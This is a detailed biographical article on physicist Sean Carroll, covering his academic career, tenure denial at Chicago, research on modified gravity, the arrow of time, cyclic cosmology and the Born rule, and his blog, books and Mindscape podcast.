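# Sean Carroll: his career in physics, his books and podcast, and how he came to speak about AI

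## Education and academic posts, from Villanova to Johns Hopkins

Sean Michael Carroll (born October 5, 1966, in Philadelphia) is an American theoretical physicist and philosopher. He is Homewood Professor of Natural Philosophy at Johns Hopkins University in Baltimore, hosts the podcast Mindscape and writes popular books on physics. He is not Sean B. Carroll, the biologist. Since 2023 he has also spoken at length about artificial intelligence, though he has never held a post in that field. He draws on his background in both physics and philosophy when he discusses it.

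The dates below come from Carroll's CV, which runs to about 2020, and for later years from the *About Sean* page of his website.

| Years | Institution | Position |
|---|---|---|
| 1984–1988 | Villanova University | Undergraduate, astronomy and astrophysics |
| 1988–1993 | Harvard University | Doctoral student, astronomy |
| 1993–1996 | Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) | Postdoctoral researcher |
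| 1996–1999 | Institute for Theoretical Physics, Santa Barbara | Postdoctoral researcher |
| 1999–2006 | University of Chicago | Assistant professor of physics |
| 2006–2014 | California Institute of Technology (Caltech) | Senior research associate |
| 2014–2022 | Caltech | Research professor |
| 2019– | Santa Fe Institute | External professor |
| 2022– | Johns Hopkins University | Homewood Professor of Natural Philosophy |

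### A physicist with astronomy degrees

Carroll has no degree in physics. He earned two bachelor's degrees at Villanova, a Catholic university outside Philadelphia, one in astronomy and astrophysics and one through the honors program. His CV lists physics and philosophy as minors, though some short biographies include philosophy in the degree itself.

The fullest account of these years is *Interview of Sean Carroll* (2021), an oral history that David Zierler recorded for the American Institute of Physics. In it, Carroll recalled that one more laboratory course would have earned him a physics degree as well, but that he decided against it because lab work did not appeal to him. He chose Villanova for its full-tuition scholarship. The university required three semesters of philosophy, but he took six, and he liked moral and political philosophy better than the philosophy of science.

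Harvard's physics department rejected Carroll, so he talked his way into the astronomy department. It assigned him to George Field, an authority on the gas between stars and galaxies, who was then teaching himself the cosmology of the early universe. Field worked through long calculations with him but never gave him a research problem, and Carroll wrote papers with whoever interested him, including the MIT physicists Alan Guth and Edward Farhi. His 1993 thesis, *Cosmological Consequences of Topological and Geometric Phenomena in Field Theories*, collected those papers. He now thinks it was a mistake to write them without a common thread. He told Zierler that a paper should build toward something larger, which he did not learn until his second postdoctoral post.

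In 1989 Carroll and a fellow student, Ted Pyne, taught their own course on general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, to about a dozen classmates. Carroll taught the subject again at MIT in 1996, to more than fifty students, and won a teaching award for the course. He typed out notes for every lecture and later put them, some 200 pages, on the internet, where they became popular enough that publishers asked for a book. He finished the resulting graduate textbook, *Spacetime and Geometry* (2003), as a junior professor at Chicago.

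### Six years of temporary research posts

Carroll was a sought-after candidate when he began his postdoctoral post at MIT, a fixed-term research job between the doctorate and a faculty position. By the end of it he was neglected, because the field's interest had shifted to two subjects he didn't work on. The first was the cosmic microwave background, the radiation left over from the hot early universe. The COBE satellite had found faint unevenness in it in 1992, and departments wanted young cosmologists who could analyze it. The second was string theory, an attempt at a single theory of all the forces, which revived soon after.

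Carroll turned down a faculty job at the University of Virginia in the hope of a better one, then spent three years at Santa Barbara without finding it. Caltech came close to hiring him. Its physicists liked him but could not say which subfield he belonged to, and suggested that he apply for a prestigious long-term fellowship as a trial. The fellowship was awarded by a separate committee, which rejected him.

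Carroll's job prospects recovered in 1998, when two teams of astronomers, one led by his old Harvard office mate Brian Schmidt, announced that the expansion of the universe is speeding up. The most likely cause was the cosmological constant, an energy of empty space. Carroll had co-written a long review of the subject in 1992, when he was sure the constant's value was zero. He soon received job offers and chose the University of Chicago over the University of Washington. He credits the outcome to luck rather than planning.

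### Chicago and the tenure refusal

Tenure is a permanent academic appointment that a university can end only in exceptional circumstances. New assistant professors in the United States normally work toward it on probation. As Carroll described the system at Chicago, probation lasted about six years, with a review halfway through. The faculty then judged the candidate with the help of letters from outside experts. Candidates supplied only a CV and the names of possible letter-writers. He estimated that at least three in four succeeded, and it had not occurred to him that he might fail.

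The University of Chicago denied Carroll tenure in 2005. Some accounts give the year as 2006, but that is when he left. Braverman (2005) reported in *Birdwatching*, a column in the December issue of the university's magazine, that Chicago had denied him tenure "this year", and Carroll gave Zierler the same date.

Carroll announced the refusal in a blog post, *So the bad news is*, writing that it had come as a complete surprise, that a few colleagues did not think much of his research, and that he imagined "a stylistic clash". That October, Chicago also refused tenure to Daniel Drezner, a political scientist with a well-known blog, and reporters began asking whether blogging ruined careers. Carroll replied in *It's not the blog* (2005) that many of his colleagues probably did not know what a blog was. The short answer, he wrote, was that some people had found his research wanting. He allowed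 that colleagues may doubt a professor's devotion to research if he visibly spends time on other things, but thought nobody could tell how much this had influenced them.

By 2021 he was more definite, and partly blamed one badly timed year. Just before his midterm review, he spent most of his time on the textbook and on organizing a large conference, and published almost nothing. Judging by the preprint numbers on his CV, he released no original research papers between October 2001 and January 2003, only a working-group summary and a conference contribution. He suspects that some colleagues decided then that he had stopped writing papers, and didn't change their minds even after he wrote several that other physicists cited heavily. The director of his research institute at Chicago, who had asked him at the review for high-impact work, repeated the complaint after he was denied tenure. When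 Carroll pointed to the citations, the director admitted that they had surprised him.

The textbook itself hurt him. Physicists at other universities who had hoped to hire him away passed on word from Chicago that he now cared about textbooks and had lost interest in research. Several colleagues asked him why he had written it, including some who had written textbooks themselves, but only after tenure.

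Carroll thinks his breadth was another handicap, because specialists compare someone who works in their field only occasionally with the best people who work in nothing else. He had also chosen a desk among the particle theorists, where he knew least and expected to learn most. He thinks the relativity group might well have kept him.

This is Carroll's account, and he was not present for the vote. The colleagues who offered him explanations contradicted one another, and some of his evidence came secondhand from other universities. Anyone can check the publication gap, but not how it affected the decision. Chicago appears never to have explained the decision publicly. Braverman reported the refusal without giving a reason, and the only department chair in her column, Dali Yang of political science, was answering questions about Drezner.

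Carroll later drew on the episode to write a guide for young academics. Outside the Beltway's *How Not to Get Tenure* reproduces one of its rules: "Don't be too well known outside the field." He told Zierler he had made the guide harsh on purpose because most advice about tenure comes from people who got it.

### Caltech: a professor without classes

The refusal made the next job harder to find. Carroll was twelve years past his doctorate, too senior for another entry-level post, and friends at other universities told him their deans would never approve someone Chicago had just turned down. He considered leaving academia, or spending five years writing fashionable papers to make himself employable again, but decided the latter wasn't worth giving up everything else he cared about.

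Gordon Moore, a co-founder of the chipmaker Intel, had made an enormous gift to Caltech. The cosmologist Marc Kamionkowski secured a small part of it for a center for cosmology and theoretical physics, and used that money to pay Carroll's salary. Carroll arrived in 2006 as a senior research associate and became a research professor in 2014, although his website uses the later title for all sixteen years he spent there.

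A research professor has the standing of a professor but no duty to teach. Carroll still had to supervise doctoral students, apply for grants and publish. He could teach if he wished, but seldom did. His CV lists one course at Caltech, a quantum mechanics class in 2017, compared with thirteen at Chicago between 2000 and 2006, counting repeats. Carroll told Zierler that the title carries slightly less prestige than an ordinary professorship, but that it freed the large share of his week that teaching would have taken. He spent much of that time on his books and, from 2018, his podcast.

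Carroll's freedom at Caltech still had limits. He was on a renewable five-year contract, and Caltech had hired him to do theoretical cosmology. His students needed papers that hiring committees would respect, so he did more conventional research than he would have chosen. He thinks tenure would have left him freer. He recalled working hard with a student on a model of dark matter, the unseen matter whose gravity holds galaxies together, that nobody ever cited. He had come to see such work as guessing with poor odds. By January 2021 he had stopped taking students and decided not to renew his contract. He planned to write more philosophy, either at a university or as a freelancer.

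The honors on his CV include Sloan and Packard research fellowships from 2000, election as a Fellow of the American Physical Society in 2010, the American Institute of Physics' Andrew Gemant Award in 2014, a Guggenheim Fellowship in 2015 and the Gifford Lectures at Glasgow in 2016.

### The Santa Fe Institute

In 2019 Carroll added a second affiliation, at the Santa Fe Institute in New Mexico. The institute studies complex systems, in which many parts interact and produce patterns that no single part displays. Such systems occur in physics, biology, economics, computing and politics, so its researchers come from all of these fields.

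The institute keeps very few permanent faculty on site and relies on external professors, who have jobs elsewhere but visit, help organize workshops and help choose postdoctoral researchers. The institute does not pay them for this. Carroll reckoned he loses money on the arrangement because he is bad at claiming travel expenses.

The Santa Fe Institute's *Sean Carroll* profile also lists him as "fractal faculty", a title he held by March 2022. The name seems to play on "fraction" and to describe scholars who regularly give the institute part of their time while keeping a main post at a university.

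### Johns Hopkins and the case for generalists

Carroll announced his present job, as a Homewood Professor at Johns Hopkins, in a 2022 blog post titled *Johns Hopkins*. Homewood Professors are a small group, and some come from outside academia. He mentioned the former senator Barbara Mikulski and the musician Thomas Dolby. The position is permanent but untenured. The university offered to look into a tenure process if he insisted. He was tempted for symbolic reasons but decided against it, since a position outside any one department spares him most committee work.

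Homewood Professors choose the subject of their professorship, and Carroll chose natural philosophy, the name for the study of nature before science and philosophy separated. He explained the choice to a student newspaper in *Natural philosophy in the 21st century* (Bahar, 2022), saying that a natural philosopher cares about data, as a scientist does, and also about whether the foundations of a theory make logical sense. He gave the example of quantum mechanics, whose standard textbook version predicts experiments extremely well but, in his view, is not a coherent account of the world.

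He has an office in the physics department and another in philosophy, and planned to teach about one course a year in each. For his first term, in the fall of 2022, he proposed a seminar on the philosophy of physics and a first-year seminar on the physics of democracy. Statistical physics explains how large-scale regularities arise from too many particles to track individually. In the democracy seminar, he asks whether the same methods also shed light on how individual preferences add up to a collective choice. He and the philosopher Jenann Ismael also set out to create a forum for natural philosophy at the university. The work that Chicago had counted against him was now part of his job and, as he said in the announcement, would no longer be "merely tolerated".

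Carroll supports such posts partly because of how universities hire. Existing professors choose new ones, so a department of specialists tends to hire more specialists, and a candidate who works between two fields has no obvious supporter in either. He told Zierler that he had seen this on hiring committees, where physicists would set out to recruit a biophysicist and then question whether each applicant's work was really physics. Changing direction is just as hard, he argued, because grants and collaborations reward people for continuing the same work. As evidence he cited the Packard fellowship, which gave him and other young scientists about half a million dollars over five years to spend as they liked. At the closing meeting, one fellow after another described finally doing the work they had always wanted to do.

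Carroll thinks specialists should still do the large majority of academic work, perhaps 80 percent instead of the current 95, and he would like at least a few universities to try doing without departments.

Carroll's own history is decent evidence that the barrier exists. Caltech's physicists liked him but did not know where he fit, and at Chicago he connected several groups without being central to any. His history is weaker evidence that removing the barrier would produce better science, and he conceded to Zierler that the argument serves his own interests. He thinks wide reading and conversation help with foundational questions, such as where space and time come from, but help much less with building a new model of dark matter. He could not promise that his own physics had gained more than it lost, so he did what he enjoyed most.

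## Research on cosmic acceleration, time and quantum probability

The 1998 discovery that the expansion of the universe is accelerating rescued Carroll's job prospects and gave him a problem to work on. Gravity pulls matter together, so it should slow the expansion. General relativity allows the expansion to speed up if space contains dark energy, a substance with strong negative pressure. The simplest candidate is the cosmological constant, but even the smallest theoretical estimates of its value are 55 orders of magnitude too large.

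### Gravity without dark energy

In 2003 Carroll, Duvvuri and colleagues, in *Is Cosmic Speed-Up Due to New Gravitational Physics?*, proposed that there is no dark energy and that gravity departs from Einstein's theory where spacetime is almost flat. Physicists can write general relativity as a single expression, the action, from which all its equations follow. The gravitational part of the action contains only R, a number that measures how strongly spacetime curves at each point. The proposal replaces R with

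R − μ⁴/R

where μ is a new constant of nature. Another group, led by Salvatore Capozziello, had suggested a similar change a few months earlier.

The size of the new term relative to the old one is μ⁴/R², so the correction is one part in a million when R is a thousand times μ², and the two terms are equally large when R equals μ². Carroll and his coauthors set μ at about 10⁻³³ electronvolts, which makes μ² comparable to the average curvature of the universe today. When the universe was young and dense, R was far larger, so the expansion followed Einstein's equations. As matter thinned out, R fell and the correction began to matter.

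In general relativity without dark energy, empty space can be perfectly flat, with R = 0, but the new equations do not allow this. For empty space of constant curvature they reduce to R² = 3μ⁴, and the positive solution, R = √3 μ², describes de Sitter space, an empty universe whose expansion accelerates. This solution is unstable, though it takes about the present age of the universe to break down. Depending on how it started, the universe would more likely end up either with distances growing as the square of time, which is still acceleration, or in a singularity, where the rate of change of the expansion becomes infinite.

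The four authors acknowledged that they had picked μ to fit the data, which they thought no more attractive than picking a value for the cosmological constant, and that they had not explained why the energy of empty space is so small. Their simplest version also fitted the data poorly, because it acts like dark energy whose pressure is −2/3 of its energy density, just outside the range of −1.45 to −0.74 that observations then allowed. Replacing 1/R with 1/R² changes this ratio to about −0.82, inside the range.

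They expected the theory to agree with measurements in the solar system, provided μ was small enough. Two papers disputed this the following month. Chiba, in *1/R Gravity and Scalar-Tensor Gravity*, showed that the theory is equivalent to general relativity with an additional field that also transmits a force. The lighter such a field is, the farther its force reaches, and this one is so light that it would act at full strength across the solar system. A quantity called γ measures how much a mass curves the space around it. It equals 1 in general relativity and 1/2 in the new theory, so starlight passing the Sun would bend only three-quarters as much as Einstein predicted. Measurements had already shown that γ lies within 0.0003 of 1.

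Dolgov and Kawasaki, in *Can modified gravity explain accelerated cosmic expansion?*, found a different fault. If the curvature inside an ordinary object, such as the Earth, starts close to its usual value, a small disturbance grows out of control in about 10⁻²⁶ seconds. A smaller μ makes the growth faster, because μ⁴ is in the denominator of the term responsible.

Several physicists defended the theory against Chiba by pointing out that its equations permit the same spacetime around the Sun as general relativity, apart from a negligible cosmological constant. Erickcek, Smith and Kamionkowski replied in *Solar System tests do rule out 1/R gravity* (2006) that the equations permit this solution but the Sun does not produce it. They compared the mistake to ignoring the charge inside a ball and concluding that there is no electric field around it, because zero field satisfies the equations for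 empty space. When they matched the solution outside the Sun to the one inside, they got γ = 1/2 again, and by then measurements had put γ at 1 to within a few parts in 100,000. They also faulted Dolgov and Kawasaki for assuming that curvature inside matter has its usual value. Even so, the two objections complement each other, because the curvature inside matter is violently unstable if it starts near its usual value, and the Sun's gravity comes out wrong if it stays low.

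That ruled out the original theory, and Carroll seems to have accepted the result. Erickcek and her coauthors, one of them the cosmologist who had brought him to Caltech, listed him as a coauthor of their planned follow-up. *Stable, Accelerating Universes in Modified Gravity* (2007) tries to rescue the theory by treating the 1/R term only as a small correction. This version passes the solar-system tests easily, but the method breaks down in a vacuum. The broader idea of altering the action survives. In *Solar System constraints to general f(R) gravity*, Chiba, Smith and Erickcek worked out when the objection applies to other functions of R. A theory can escape it if its extra field is heavy enough to have only a short range.

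### An arrow of time from empty space

Carroll's next major proposal, about the arrow of time (the difference between past and future), relied on the cosmological constant he had just tried to replace. Cream stirred into coffee does not unmix, although the laws governing the molecules work equally well in both directions of time. Physicists explain this with entropy, which measures how many microscopic arrangements of a system look the same from outside (strictly, the logarithm of that number). Far more arrangements look like uniformly brown coffee than like a white layer on a black one, so a system that starts with low entropy almost always moves toward higher entropy. This accounts for the arrow of time only if the universe began with very low entropy, and nobody knows why it did.

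In 2004, Carroll and Chen quantified the puzzle in *Spontaneous Inflation and the Origin of the Arrow of Time*. The matter and radiation in the early observable universe had an entropy of about 10⁸⁸. Large black holes have since raised the total to about 10⁹⁹. If all the mass were in a single black hole, the entropy would be 10¹²¹.

Chance is one possible explanation, but it implies that nearly all observers are brains that formed at random, complete with false memories, and cosmologists generally reject any theory with this consequence. A system at maximum entropy occasionally fluctuates to lower entropy, and our universe might be such a fluctuation. But small fluctuations are enormously more common than large ones, and a single brain needs a far smaller fluctuation than a whole universe does. These observers are called "Boltzmann brains", after the physicist Ludwig Boltzmann. If nearly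 all observers were Boltzmann brains, we would have no reason to trust our memories or our science.

Carroll and Chen questioned the assumption that entropy has a maximum. They compared the universe to a ball on a slope that descends forever. The ball rolls up from far away, stops for an instant and rolls back down, so it is almost always moving. If entropy can always increase, a universe with changing entropy needs no special explanation.

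Their scenario begins with an arbitrary state of the universe. Matter collects into black holes, the black holes evaporate into radiation, and the expansion of space thins the radiation until almost nothing is left. This nearly empty space has little entropy per cubic meter but an enormous total because it is so large. The cosmological constant gives it a tiny temperature, so the fields in it fluctuate. One of them is the inflaton, a hypothetical field that would drive inflation, the burst of extremely rapid expansion that many cosmologists think our universe began with. Very rarely, a fluctuation raises the inflaton's energy in a small patch enough to start inflation there.

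For any one small region of space and time, Carroll and Chen estimated the chance as one divided by a 1 followed by 10^(10⁵⁶) zeros, and remarked in a footnote that this might be the smallest positive number in the history of physics. Endless time and space still make the event certain somewhere. Inflation that starts at such high energy never ends everywhere at once. It keeps producing regions that cool into universes like ours, and the total entropy rises without limit. The patch has very little entropy, but more than the speck of empty space it grew from, so entropy never has to fall.

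None of these steps depends on the direction of time. Working backward from the starting state, Carroll and Chen found that universes also form in the remote past, with their arrow of time reversed. Inhabitants on each side would think of those on the other side as living in the past.

The model's weakest point is the claim that entropy has no maximum. *On the Carroll-Chen Model* (2013), a philosophical critique, argues that Carroll and Chen cannot plausibly maintain this claim, and that their account is too inconsistent and incomplete to count as a scientific explanation. It also disputes their account of how new universes form. Carroll later described this as a quantum process in which a baby universe splits off, an idea he took from work by Farhi, Guth and a third physicist. Carroll and Chen had already conceded part of this criticism. They assumed that the universe has infinitely many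 degrees of freedom (independent ways it can vary), and they calculated the inflaton's fluctuations in a fixed space, ignoring their effect on space itself. A friendlier reply, *Comment on "Spontaneous Inflation and the Origin of the Arrow of Time"* (2004), accepts unlimited entropy but argues that a typical starting state has an arrow of time that points only one way.

No observation has decided the question. Carroll still offers the model as proof that the universe's low-entropy beginning can be explained, though he admits that this explanation may be wrong.

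### A universe that repeats

More recently Carroll has worked out what follows if the critics are right and entropy has a maximum. The possible states of a quantum system form a space called Hilbert space, whose number of dimensions limits how much entropy the system can have. Studies of black holes and de Sitter space suggest that this number may be finite for the region any observer can see, and perhaps for the whole universe. A finite system eventually returns arbitrarily close to any state it has been in, but it spends almost all its time near maximum entropy, which again raises the problem of Boltzmann brains.

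In *Toward a Phenomenologically Acceptable Quantum Cyclic Universe*, Carroll, Diachenko and Dulani (2026) found a way around this problem. A quantum state is a combination of states with definite energies, each of which behaves like a clock hand turning at a fixed speed. If the speeds are unrelated, the hands never return to exactly the same arrangement, and over time they pass close to every possible one, including all those in which small fluctuations produce brains. If every speed is a whole-number multiple of one basic speed, all the hands return to their starting positions together. The universe then follows a closed loop that misses most arrangements, and it can return to a low-entropy beginning long before many brains have formed.

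The three authors tested this on a small simulated system with 111 dimensions, which they divided into groups of 1, 10 and 100 to represent low, middle and high entropy. The system started in the smallest group. Its entropy rose quickly, stayed near the maximum with small dips, and dropped sharply back to zero once per cycle. They interpret the drop as a bounce, in which a collapsing universe becomes an expanding one. Entropy rises away from the bounce in both directions, so observers on either side would call it their Big Bang.

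Ordinary observers outnumber Boltzmann brains only if a cycle lasts less than about e^(10⁶⁶) years. The minimum length of a cycle is about 10 billion years. Carroll and his coauthors think a period in this range is reasonable, but they had little basis for estimating it. By one of their estimates, a cycle could last e^(10¹²²) years, long enough for Boltzmann brains to outnumber ordinary observers.

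In their 2004 model, Carroll and Chen tried to explain how the universe's low-entropy beginning could emerge from an ordinary state. The new cyclic model assumes that beginning, along with the special energies, and the authors write "We have no idea" about the reason for either. In 2004 Carroll had doubted that any theory of fluctuations around maximum entropy could solve the problem. When listeners asked about the new paper in the August 2026 question-and-answer episode of Mindscape, he called it a loophole in an argument he had thought airtight. His credence, or degree of belief, that it described the actual history of the universe was "not zero, but small".

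### Probability when every outcome occurs

The cyclic model also assumes the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, which Hugh Everett proposed in 1957. Quantum theory gives every possible result of a measurement a number called its amplitude. According to the Born rule, the probability of a result is the square of its amplitude's size. In the textbook account, the quantum state "collapses" when someone makes a measurement, leaving one result. In many-worlds, the state never collapses, and every result occurs on its own branch of the universe, with its own copy of the observer.

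If both results of a measurement are certain to happen, it is unclear what it means to give one of them a probability of 1/3. Counting branches gives the wrong numbers, since two results would always have equal chances. The cyclic model also depends on an answer, because Carroll and his coauthors weight the observers on each branch by that branch's squared amplitude when they compare ordinary observers with Boltzmann brains.

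In *Self-Locating Uncertainty and the Origin of Probability in Everettian Quantum Mechanics*, Sebens and Carroll (2014) built on an idea of the physicist Lev Vaidman and sought to explain probability through an observer's brief ignorance after a measurement. The universe has branched, but an observer who has not yet looked at the result does not know which branch she is on. She could know the complete quantum state of the universe and still be uncertain about this. On this view, probability is the credence she should give to each possibility.

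Sebens and Carroll work out those credences using what they call the epistemic separability principle. It says that the credence an observer gives to being on one branch rather than another should depend only on the state of the observer and her equipment, not on what happens elsewhere in the universe.

The first step is to show that branches with equal amplitudes deserve equal credence. Suppose a spin measurement has two results, up and down, with equal amplitudes, and a distant screen shows a star on the "up" branch and a circle on the "down" branch. Swapping the symbols does not change the credence for "up", because the screen is far from the measurement. For the same reason, it does not change the credence for being on the star's branch. But the star is on the "up" branch before the swap and the "down" branch after it, so "up" and "down" must have the same credence, 1/2. The argument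 fails for unequal amplitudes, because the swap would then change the state of the screen.

Unequal amplitudes take one more step. Let "up" have amplitude √(1/3) and "down" √(2/3):

1. Something far away, such as another particle's spin, splits the "down" branch into two equal parts. An equal split divides the amplitude by √2, and √(2/3) ÷ √2 = √(1/3).
2. There are now three branches, one "up" and two "down", all with amplitude √(1/3). Equal amplitudes mean equal credence, so each gets 1/3.
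3. The observer's credence is therefore 1/3 for "up" and 2/3 for "down".
4. The split happened far away, so by the principle it cannot have changed her credences. They were 1/3 and 2/3 all along, which are the squares of the original amplitudes.

The same steps show the problem with plain branch counting. It would give "up" a credence of 1/2 before the split and 1/3 after it, so a distant event would change the odds of a local result.

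Kent (2014), in *Does it Make Sense to Speak of Self-Locating Uncertainty*, rejected the starting point. He thought the problems he found were probably enough to "doom" the whole approach, and he asked for a much more careful account of how the mathematics corresponds to physical events. One difficulty arises just before the observer looks, when her brain is in the same state on both branches. It is not obvious that there are already two observers then, one on each branch. If a single observer is present on both, she has nothing to be uncertain about.

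The philosophers Richard Dawid and Simon Friederich dispute the principle itself. Sebens and Carroll had presented the quantum version as a special case of a general rule of good reasoning. Dawid and Friederich argue that the quantum version does not follow from the general rule, and that the only reason to believe it is the success of quantum mechanics, including the Born rule. If so, using it to derive the Born rule is circular.

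In August 2026 Carroll told a listener that he still held the principle, but that it really applies only to many-worlds. Within a single universe, he gives equal credence to being any of several indistinguishable observers, but in many-worlds he gives more to being one on a branch with a larger amplitude. This makes the second objection harder to answer, because a principle that applies only to many-worlds can get little support from reasoning about other cases. The derivation shows that anyone who accepts its picture of the observer, and who thinks distant events should not affect local odds, must accept the Born rule. It is still disputed whether believers in many-worlds have independent reason to accept those premises.

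### Complexity and the coffee cup

Carroll's interest in entropy also led him to emergence, the way large-scale patterns arise from simple parts. Coffee and cream look simple before and after they mix, but in between they form intricate swirls. Aaronson, Carroll and Ouellette (2014), in *Quantifying the Rise and Fall of Complexity in Closed Systems*, tried to measure this with a computer model they called the "Coffee Automaton". They blurred an image of the simulated cup and used the compressed file's size to measure its complexity, which seemed to rise and then fall while entropy only rose. Within days the mathematician Brent Werness found a serious error. Aaronson explained in an update to his blog post that the complexity in that model never becomes large, and that the apparent rise and fall probably came from rounding at the border between coffee and cream. He hoped to publish a corrected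 version within a few months, but in August 2026 Carroll said it was still a few paragraphs short of finished. Carroll added that complexity does rise and then fall in a different model when the calculation is done correctly.

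## The blog, the books and the Mindscape podcast

Carroll began writing for the public the year before Chicago denied him tenure, and Caltech later gave him the free time to do much more of it. In Caltech Magazine's *Sean Carroll Versus the "Science Silo"*, he said he writes books and records conversations mainly to develop ideas, so this work "isn't really outreach". He seldom sets out to teach established physics.

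### From Preposterous Universe to Cosmic Variance and back

Carroll opened his first blog, Preposterous Universe, on February 29, 2004, according to its *About This Blog* page. In the first post, he called it a blow against "the hyperspecialization of the modern academy". He also wanted somewhere to complain about NASA's recent decision to stop servicing the Hubble Space Telescope. The name refers to cosmologists' finding that the universe is 5 percent ordinary matter, 25 percent dark matter and 70 percent dark energy, a mix that fits the data but makes little sense. It is also a joke about *The Elegant Universe*, Brian Greene's book on string theory. Carroll wrote on Preposterous Universe in March 2004 that only a string theorist who never went out to look at the universe could find it elegant.

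In July 2005 he closed the blog and started another, Cosmic Variance, with four other physicists: JoAnne Hewett, Clifford Johnson, Risa Wechsler and Mark Trodden, a coauthor of the 2003 paper on gravity without dark energy. In a 2006 essay for the American Physical Society, Carroll reported that the site had about three thousand visits a day. He spent perhaps half an hour a day blogging. Because the site had several authors, it could keep going when one of them stopped posting for a while.

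The essay gives an example of what a blog could do that a newspaper could not. The astronomer Bradley Schaefer had used gamma-ray bursts, explosions visible across most of the universe, to measure cosmic acceleration, and his results hinted that dark energy was growing denser. After newspapers covered it, the bloggers posted an explanation with links to the technical details, and Schaefer joined the comments to clear up points in the press reports. Carroll predicted that blogs would do more to excite the public about science than Carl Sagan's television series *Cosmos* or Stephen Hawking's *A Brief History of Time* had. He had given up that hope by 2021, when he told Zierler that blogging had been a bubble. Professional journalism had absorbed some of it and social media most of the rest.

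Cosmic Variance moved to *Discover* magazine's website, and in December 2012 Carroll left the blog, on good terms with his colleagues, to write on his own site again. In his first post there, he explained that he wanted a less formal blog that nobody else was responsible for.

### The first three books

Carroll's textbook *Spacetime and Geometry* (2003) covers the mathematics of curved spaces before applying it to gravity, black holes and cosmology. Carroll thinks undergraduates can learn this mathematics early if it is taught gently, though some authors postpone it for them.

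Around 2006 Carroll proposed a book on the accelerating universe to the literary agent Katinka Matson, who turned it down as dull. Soon afterward her husband and fellow agent, John Brockman, evidently unaware of this, wrote to Carroll suggesting that he write a book. Matson then asked Carroll what he really cared about, and he said the arrow of time. That became the subject of his first popular book, *From Eternity to Here* (2010), in which he traces every difference between past and future, including the fact that people remember only the past, to the universe's low-entropy beginning.

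Late in 2011, physicists at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, saw hints of the Higgs boson, the last undiscovered particle in their standard theory. Carroll's editor, Stephen Morrow, wanted his next book to be about the Higgs and to be written within six months, before the expected announcement. Carroll refused because he had no ideas of his own about the particle, but changed his mind when Morrow offered him enough money. CERN announced the discovery earlier than expected, on July 4, 2012, so Carroll was able to describe the announcement in *The Particle at the End of the Universe* (2012). In it he argues that the Higgs matters because it reveals a field filling all of space, without which electrons and other elementary particles would have no mass. The book won the Royal Society's science book prize in 2013, which Carroll credits more to the particle than to his prose.

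### *The Big Picture* and poetic naturalism

Morrow had first knocked on Carroll's office door in Chicago around 2000, looking for authors. Carroll told him the world had enough cosmology books and needed one by a scientist arguing that God does not exist. Morrow's publisher declined because nobody knew who Carroll was. After Carroll won the Royal Society prize, he could choose his own subject, and he returned to something close to that idea in *The Big Picture* (2016), his first *New York Times* bestseller.

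Its thesis is naturalism, the view that only the natural world exists, that it follows regular laws, and that people learn about it by observing it. Science has not explained how the universe or life began, or what consciousness is, but Carroll argues that the answers will not require anything outside nature. He calls his version poetic naturalism. It holds that there are many valid ways of talking about the one natural world, each useful at its own level. These descriptions must agree with the world and with one another, and which one to use depends on a person's purpose.

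A sealed one-liter can of air at room temperature contains about 2.5 × 10²² molecules, and a full description in classical physics would give the position and velocity of each. An engineer ignores these details and uses volume, pressure and temperature. If she heats the can from 20 °C to 80 °C, its absolute temperature rises from 293 to 353 kelvins, and she can use the gas law to calculate that the pressure rises in the same proportion, about 20 percent.

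Calculating from the molecules gives the same result. Heating makes them move about 10 percent faster on average, so each hits the wall about 10 percent harder and about 10 percent more often, which raises the pressure by about 20 percent (1.1 × 1.1 ≈ 1.2). Carroll considers temperature real, even though no single molecule has one, because it belongs to a description that works. Many arrangements of molecules have the same temperature, but the temperature cannot change unless the molecules do something different. Philosophers call this one-way dependence supervenience.

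The engineer's description also leaves out the molecules' small fluctuations, as Carroll noted in Mindscape's *AMA July 2026* (2026). A listener, Ercan Serteli, asked what makes such a description useful. A theory that labels every possible state "zero" and predicts that zero will always follow zero is never wrong, but it is useless. A good higher-level description therefore has to discard most of the detail and still distinguish the things people want to know about.

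Carroll applies the same approach to people. A list of the atoms in someone's body includes no choices, but nobody can use such a list to predict what a person will do, and describing people by their reasons and decisions works well. He therefore considers free will compatible with physical law, and thinks the apparent conflict comes from mixing the two kinds of description.

Carroll bases his argument about consciousness on the core theory, the physicist Frank Wilczek's name for the standard theory of particles combined with general relativity. Physicists do not know what dark matter is or how gravity works inside a black hole, but they do know the particles and forces that make up a human body, and Carroll expects no future discovery to change that part of the theory. He sees consciousness as a higher-level way of describing what some arrangements of those particles do. He conceded to Zierler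 that the argument assumes everything is physical, so it cannot prove that nothing else exists.

The philosopher David Chalmers, an early guest on Mindscape, rejects the comparison between consciousness and temperature. The motions of molecules determine temperature, but Chalmers argues that the physical facts do not determine whether anyone has experiences, because one can coherently imagine a "zombie", an atom-for-atom copy of a person that talks and behaves normally but feels nothing. If such a creature is possible even in principle, consciousness is something beyond the physics.

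Carroll replies that anyone who thinks the core theory is not enough should point to the equation that fails and say how to change it. That is a fair demand of someone who believes the mind moves atoms. Chalmers can answer that no equation fails, since his zombie obeys all of them. But then experience makes no difference to what anyone does or says. In *The Big Picture*, Carroll points out that the zombie would also insist that it was conscious, for the same physical reasons as its human twin, so the human's insistence could not be evidence of anything extra. This argument makes Chalmers's position harder to accept, but it does not explain why there is experience at all. Carroll agrees that no one has explained this yet and that doing so will be very hard. He thinks it will still be easier than adding a new ingredient to physics that no experiment has detected.

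Robert Crease, who reviewed the book for *Nature*, thought Carroll handled such questions too quickly. He admired the ambition but compared Carroll to an enthusiastic tour guide who does not live in the city.

**Morality.** Moral language is different because no measurement can check it. Two people may agree on every biological fact about an embryo and still disagree about whether it is wrong to experiment on it. Carroll is a moral constructivist, meaning he thinks people make moral rules by starting from what they already care about and working out, alone and together, what follows. On this view, there are no moral facts for science to discover. He distinguishes this from relativism, which he takes to mean that outsiders have no standing to judge another culture's morals. A constructivist can condemn cruelty anywhere and try to stop it. Carroll accepts that a constructivist cannot show that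 a cruel person who reasons consistently has made a factual mistake.

### Many worlds, equations and two unfinished books

In *Something Deeply Hidden* (2019), Carroll argues that many-worlds is the simplest interpretation of quantum mechanics and that space itself may emerge from the quantum state. The book only just reached the bestseller list. He expects it to have its main effect in ten or twenty years, when students who read it before university become physicists who take the foundations of quantum mechanics seriously.

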